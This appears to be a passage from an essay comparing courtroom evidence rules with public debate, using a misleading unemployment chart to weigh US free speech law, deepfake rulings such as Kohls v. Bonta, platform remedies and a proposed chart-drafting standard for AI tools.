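The chart is easiest to fix before publication, when the model can draw the bars from zero, title them "Unemployment up 0.4 points, from 4.0% to 4.4%", and offer the line chart if the volunteer wants something more striking. Once the chart is online, the volunteer can replace it, or the platform can attach a corrected version. Attaching a corrected version has better experimental support than adding a written warning.

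Taking the post down would correspond to excluding an exhibit. That seems excessive for a chart whose figures are right, since it would also remove useful information. The UK's statistics regulator could tell the campaign that the chart misleads, if the case met its higher threshold for speaking during elections. An American regulator probably could not do anything.

### What a trial has and public debate lacks

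The example went smoothly because the same imaginary checker could run every step. In practice, courts depend on six features that public debate has only in part, or not at all:

| Feature of a trial | Nearest public substitute | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | Fact-checkers, Community Notes raters, the UK's statistics regulator | Nobody has to obey them |
| Opponent with a motive to object | A rival campaign | It may never see the chart |
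| Notice | Publishing the data with the chart | It comes at the same time as the chart |
| Closed record | None | Viewers see other material, good and bad |
| Captive audience | None | Most viewers never see the reply |
| Appeal | A platform's complaints procedure | The election may be over first |

Of the roles in the court's procedure, the opponent's has the best substitute in public debate, at least in an election. The governing party has a strong motive to notice that the axis starts at 3.8, and it has people who can redraw the bars. But the volunteer could post the chart in a closed messaging group, where nobody with a motive to object would see it. Rivals also attack fair charts, and online no judge can overrule an unfounded objection, so it stays up beside the sound ones.

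Advance notice of a chart matters less to the other side than access to its data, since Rule 107 doesn't guarantee notice for illustrative aids. A campaign that posted its source table with the chart would give opponents roughly the access that Rule 1006 gives them before a summary chart goes to the jury, though they would get it only when the chart was published.

Public debate has no equivalent of a trial's closed record, so excluding a chart has a different effect there. Jurors decide only on the admitted exhibits, so a judge who excludes a chart keeps it from them. If a platform removes the unemployment chart, people can find it elsewhere, and some will conclude that the platform is hiding bad news about jobs. Philosophers use the term epistemic paternalism for interfering with people's inquiry, without their consent, for the good of their own beliefs. Joshi objects in *Science Communication,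 Paternalism, and Spillovers* that pieces of evidence interact, so withholding one can distort beliefs that the paternalist never meant to affect. Anyone who withholds evidence therefore has to know an unusual amount about what else people believe. This objection applies much more strongly to removing a chart than to correcting it, because a correction adds evidence. An open record also has an advantage, since a viewer who doubts the chart can look up the unemployment rate in a minute, which jurors are not allowed to do.

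The biggest practical problem is probably that the audience is no longer captive. Jurors have to sit through cross-examination, but someone scrolling past a chart may look at it for two seconds and never see a reply. So the protections that matter are those inside the image: an axis that starts at zero, a title that states the change, and a source printed underneath. A screenshot keeps these but usually cuts off a note attached to the post.

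Some places allow appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, lets users take a platform's decision to a certified outside body. But two weeks before an election, an appeal will usually be decided too late to matter. This favors remedies that a platform can easily reverse. It can delete a mistaken note, but it can't recover the readers a post lost while it was down.

### Free speech law

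In the United States, the First Amendment largely determines what a government could do about the chart. *Participatory Democracy and Free Speech* (2011), drawing on the law professor Robert Post, explains that the strongest protection applies mainly to "public discourse", which covers speech on matters of public concern and expression in settings that democracy depends on, such as books, films and the internet. The volunteer's post is clearly public discourse.

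Even deliberate lies get some protection there. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under federal law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down. The justices disagreed about the reasons, but most rejected the government's view that false statements have no constitutional protection. Laws against particular lies, such as fraud, normally require some concrete harm as well. A volunteer who publishes two correct unemployment rates on a misleading axis is surely protected too.

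Commercial advertising is different because, under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. If an insurer used the same two bars to sell job-loss insurance, a regulator could object to the axis. A checker who wants to know whether the law can help should first check what, if anything, the publisher is selling.

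#### The rulings on election deepfakes

The fullest recent example of how courts treat laws aimed at AI content in politics is *Kohls v. Bonta*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in 2025. Christopher Kohls, a satirist who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, challenged AB 2839, a California law that prohibited "materially deceptive" audio and video about candidates and elections. The term covered digitally created or altered content that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record.

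The law wouldn't have covered the unemployment chart, which shows no candidate, election official or voting machine. According to the earlier order in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), California defined a deepfake by the creation or swapping of a person's likeness, image or voice, which the chart doesn't involve. But a law on misleading charts would face much the same objections.

Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. Because the law singled out speech by its topic, it also had to be the least restrictive way of serving that interest. Mendez found that it wasn't, and several of his reasons carry over:

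- The law punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. A ban on charts that exaggerate bad economic news would have the same bias.
- Anyone who received the content could sue, which he thought would let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar". Every voter who saw the chart could be such a plaintiff.
- The state hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. He mentioned fact-checking, public education, Community Notes and Grok, the chatbot on X. For a chart, an opponent's redrawn version is milder still.
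- The law allowed satire only with a disclaimer, which in many videos would have filled the whole screen. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke".

Most people propose labels instead of bans, so the last reason matters a good deal. Mendez cited a Ninth Circuit ruling that even a pure transparency measure gets strict scrutiny, the hardest test in free speech law, if it compels noncommercial speech. A caption reading "axis starts at 3.8%" would be far less of a burden than a full-screen warning, but a state that forced a campaign to print it would still have to pass that test. A state that forced the campaign to publish its data might have to pass it too.

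Mendez's reasoning about milder measures is open to question. California's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. The satirists' expert replied that crowdsourced notes were already working at scale. Mendez put the burden of proof on the state, as the law requires, so his ruling doesn't establish that notes correct false impressions. The experiments on warnings and corrections suggest that such measures do so only partly.

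A companion law, AB 2655, would have required platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down too, relying on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post (Washington Times, 2025). A law requiring platforms to take down reported charts would probably fail for the same reason. California has appealed, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls.

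Montana's narrower law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). A political action committee accused of breaking the law went to court, where Judge Susan Watters (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*) found that the restrictions probably violate the First Amendment (Ibrahim, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026). Her order stops Montana from applying the law to the committee and a former legislator in this election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

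These are trial court decisions, and a higher court may rule differently. But a fabricated video of a candidate is much easier for a legislature to regulate than a chart of true figures. If states can't require a label on the video, they are unlikely to succeed in regulating the chart's axis.

### Other objections to the analogy

#### A courtroom is not a country

Courts have rules of evidence because they don't trust open competition between ideas to produce the truth, as the philosopher Brian Leiter noted in Illing's *A philosopher makes the case against free speech* (2019). Illing, his interviewer, objected that a courtroom is different from a political community.

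Peters gives the most careful account of the difference. He notes that evidence rules censor what people may tell a branch of government, yet when he wrote, the Supreme Court had never considered a free speech challenge to one. He thinks the rules are legitimate because they protect each side's chance to take a full and fair part in a decision that will bind it. They also keep courts to their job of applying policies that other people have made, which a court can't do faithfully if it gets the facts wrong.

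The second reason fails in politics, where citizens are making the policy. Nobody has the standing to decide beforehand which facts they may consider, and excluding some would frustrate the people who think those facts matter. Peters concludes that democracies can't legitimately impose such limits on political speech. He tentatively suggests that a government may restrain some speakers when they would otherwise drown out others. A single slanted chart doesn't drown out other speakers, though a campaign that flooded every feed with such charts might come closer to doing so.

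Ehrenberg (2015) argues in *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge* that excluding hearsay helps keep jurors' thinking as strict as the trial's standard of proof requires. Voters, unlike jurors, have no standard of proof. One may want only a rough idea of the economy, and another may decide how to vote based on the chart, so it is hard to say how strict a rule for both should be.

These arguments are strong against a law banning the chart but much weaker against redrawing it, because the new version leaves out no facts. Voters would still learn that the rate rose from 4.0% to 4.4%, and could still be furious about it. And when a publisher corrects a chart voluntarily, the state isn't deciding what citizens may consider.

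Joseph Blocher, another law professor, notes in *Free Speech and Justified True Belief* (2019) that courts care about good reasons as well as true conclusions, which is why they require a foundation for evidence and reliable methods from experts. He would make justified belief the goal of free speech without making it a condition of protection, and he says that courtroom rules can't simply carry over to public discourse. On this view, tools and newsrooms should routinely check where a chart's numbers came from, but nobody should be fined for failing to do so.

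#### Scale

If people posted 100,000 charts a day and each took six minutes to review, a platform would need 1,250 reviewers working eight-hour days. Courts avoid this kind of workload because judges mostly rule on exhibits that someone objects to. If a platform reviewed only charts that had both a specific objection and a large audience, and one chart in 500 qualified, it would need three reviewers. Charts that nobody objected to would get through, as unchallenged exhibits often do at trial.

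Fixed rules also save time. Schauer's *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law* (2012) defends rules that exclude whole classes of evidence, which critics since Jeremy Bentham have opposed because they want judges to assess each item on its merits. A rule that a chart's bars must start at zero is of the same type. It would be wrong for some charts, such as the freezer chart that needed to show a contract's limit, so it should give way when the chart's maker states a good reason. But a computer can apply it to millions of charts without guessing what viewers will think.

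#### Bias in whoever judges

Leiter (2022), in *The Epistemology of the Internet and the Regulation of Speech in America*, argues that the internet has removed the gatekeepers who used to check accuracy, and he proposes liability for certain kinds of false speech. But he also says the main reason to doubt speech regulation is that regulators are unreliable and often have bad motives. Leiter (2015), in an earlier blog post titled *"The Case Against Free Speech," revised*, went further and called America's libertarian approach to speech basically right, given its political culture.

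Speech rules can reduce discussion even when no one has a bad motive. After the Federal Communications Commission effectively barred radio stations from advocacy in 1940, many stopped discussing controversial issues altogether, according to Leiter. A newspaper facing penalties for slanted charts might likewise print fewer charts.

A numerical limit looks like an answer to bias, but it can bring in a bias of its own. Suppose a rule flagged every bar chart with a lie factor above 10. The volunteer's chart, at 20, breaks it. Now suppose unemployment had fallen from 4.4% to 4.0%, and the governing party plotted that on the same axis. The bars shrink from 0.6 to 0.2 units, a fall of 67% when the real fall is 9%, so the lie factor is only about 7.3:

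lie factor = 4.4 ÷ (4.4 − 3.8) = 7.3

The governing party's chart passes, although its bars have the same heights in the opposite order. A rule that looks neutral would therefore catch exaggerated bad news about unemployment but miss exaggerated good news. Using the smaller figure in the formula, whichever came first, fixes this and gives 20 for both charts. Reviewers can test their own judgment similarly by asking whether they would still object if the other party had posted the chart.

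### Three ways to use the procedure

The five steps could guide AI systems, bind publishers and platforms that agree to follow them, or become law:

| | Drafting standard for AI systems | Voluntary standard for publishers and platforms | Legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | The model | Editors, or a platform's reviewers | A regulator or court |
| When | Before anyone sees the chart | Before posting, or soon after | Usually weeks or months later |
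| Result for the unemployment chart | Bars from zero, with the change in the title | A replacement, or a corrected chart beside it | In the US, almost certainly nothing |
| Main weakness | The user can edit the chart or use another tool | Nobody has to join | Free speech law, and delay |

#### A drafting standard

A drafting standard looks the most promising, because the model has the figures, the code and the prompt, and redrawing costs almost nothing. It could be short:

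1. Work out what question viewers will bring to the chart, and ask if it isn't clear.
2. Print the source and date of every figure, and mark estimates as estimates.
3. Start bars at zero unless the question requires something else.
4. If the axis starts elsewhere, mark the break and put the real change in the title.
5. Keep the data, prompt and code with the file.
6. If the user's request would mislead viewers, say how, and offer a fairer version first.

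The hard case is a volunteer who sees the fairer version and still wants the 3.8% version. A model that followed the courts' presumption in favor of admission would draw it, with both figures on the bars and the real change in the title. Viewers might still overestimate the change. But the volunteer could make the same chart in a spreadsheet in two minutes, and a company whose model refused would be claiming a veto over political charts. Refusal makes more sense when the user wants to invent figures or remove the real ones.

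Defaults would also give a few AI companies a lot of influence over how political charts look. Outsiders could monitor this fairly easily by requesting a thousand charts, swapping the parties and the direction of the change in half of them, and counting how often the axis starts above zero.

#### A voluntary standard

Publishers know a chart's purpose better than anyone, and newspapers have a reputation to protect. Campaigns have less reason to care whether a chart misleads. The Conservative Party, for example, left its housing chart up after the UK's statistics regulator told it the presentation was misleading.

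*Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* describes American platforms as largely unregulated, with extensive First Amendment protection and immunity under Section 230. A platform could therefore require political advertisers to upload the data behind any chart they pay to promote, and let anyone download it. That would copy the inspection right in Rule 1006 without a new law, and rival campaigns could check the chart against its data. Ordinary posts like the volunteer's would need a lighter system, such as a corrected chart in a Community Note.

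#### A legal rule

The law has the least room to act where misleading charts probably do the most political damage. Requirements that publishers carry a reply also have a mixed record. Peters notes that the Supreme Court upheld a duty on broadcasters to give balanced coverage but struck down a state law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. A duty to show a corrected chart beside the original would probably be closer to the newspaper law.

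Some narrower rules could survive in the United States. Mendez suggested that California could target provably false statements about when, where or how to vote, which would cover an AI-made infographic with the wrong election date. A state can also set standards for its own publications, since that doesn't restrict anyone else's speech. A rule requiring official charts to show dates in order and start their bars at zero would have stopped Georgia's health department from posting its COVID-19 chart.
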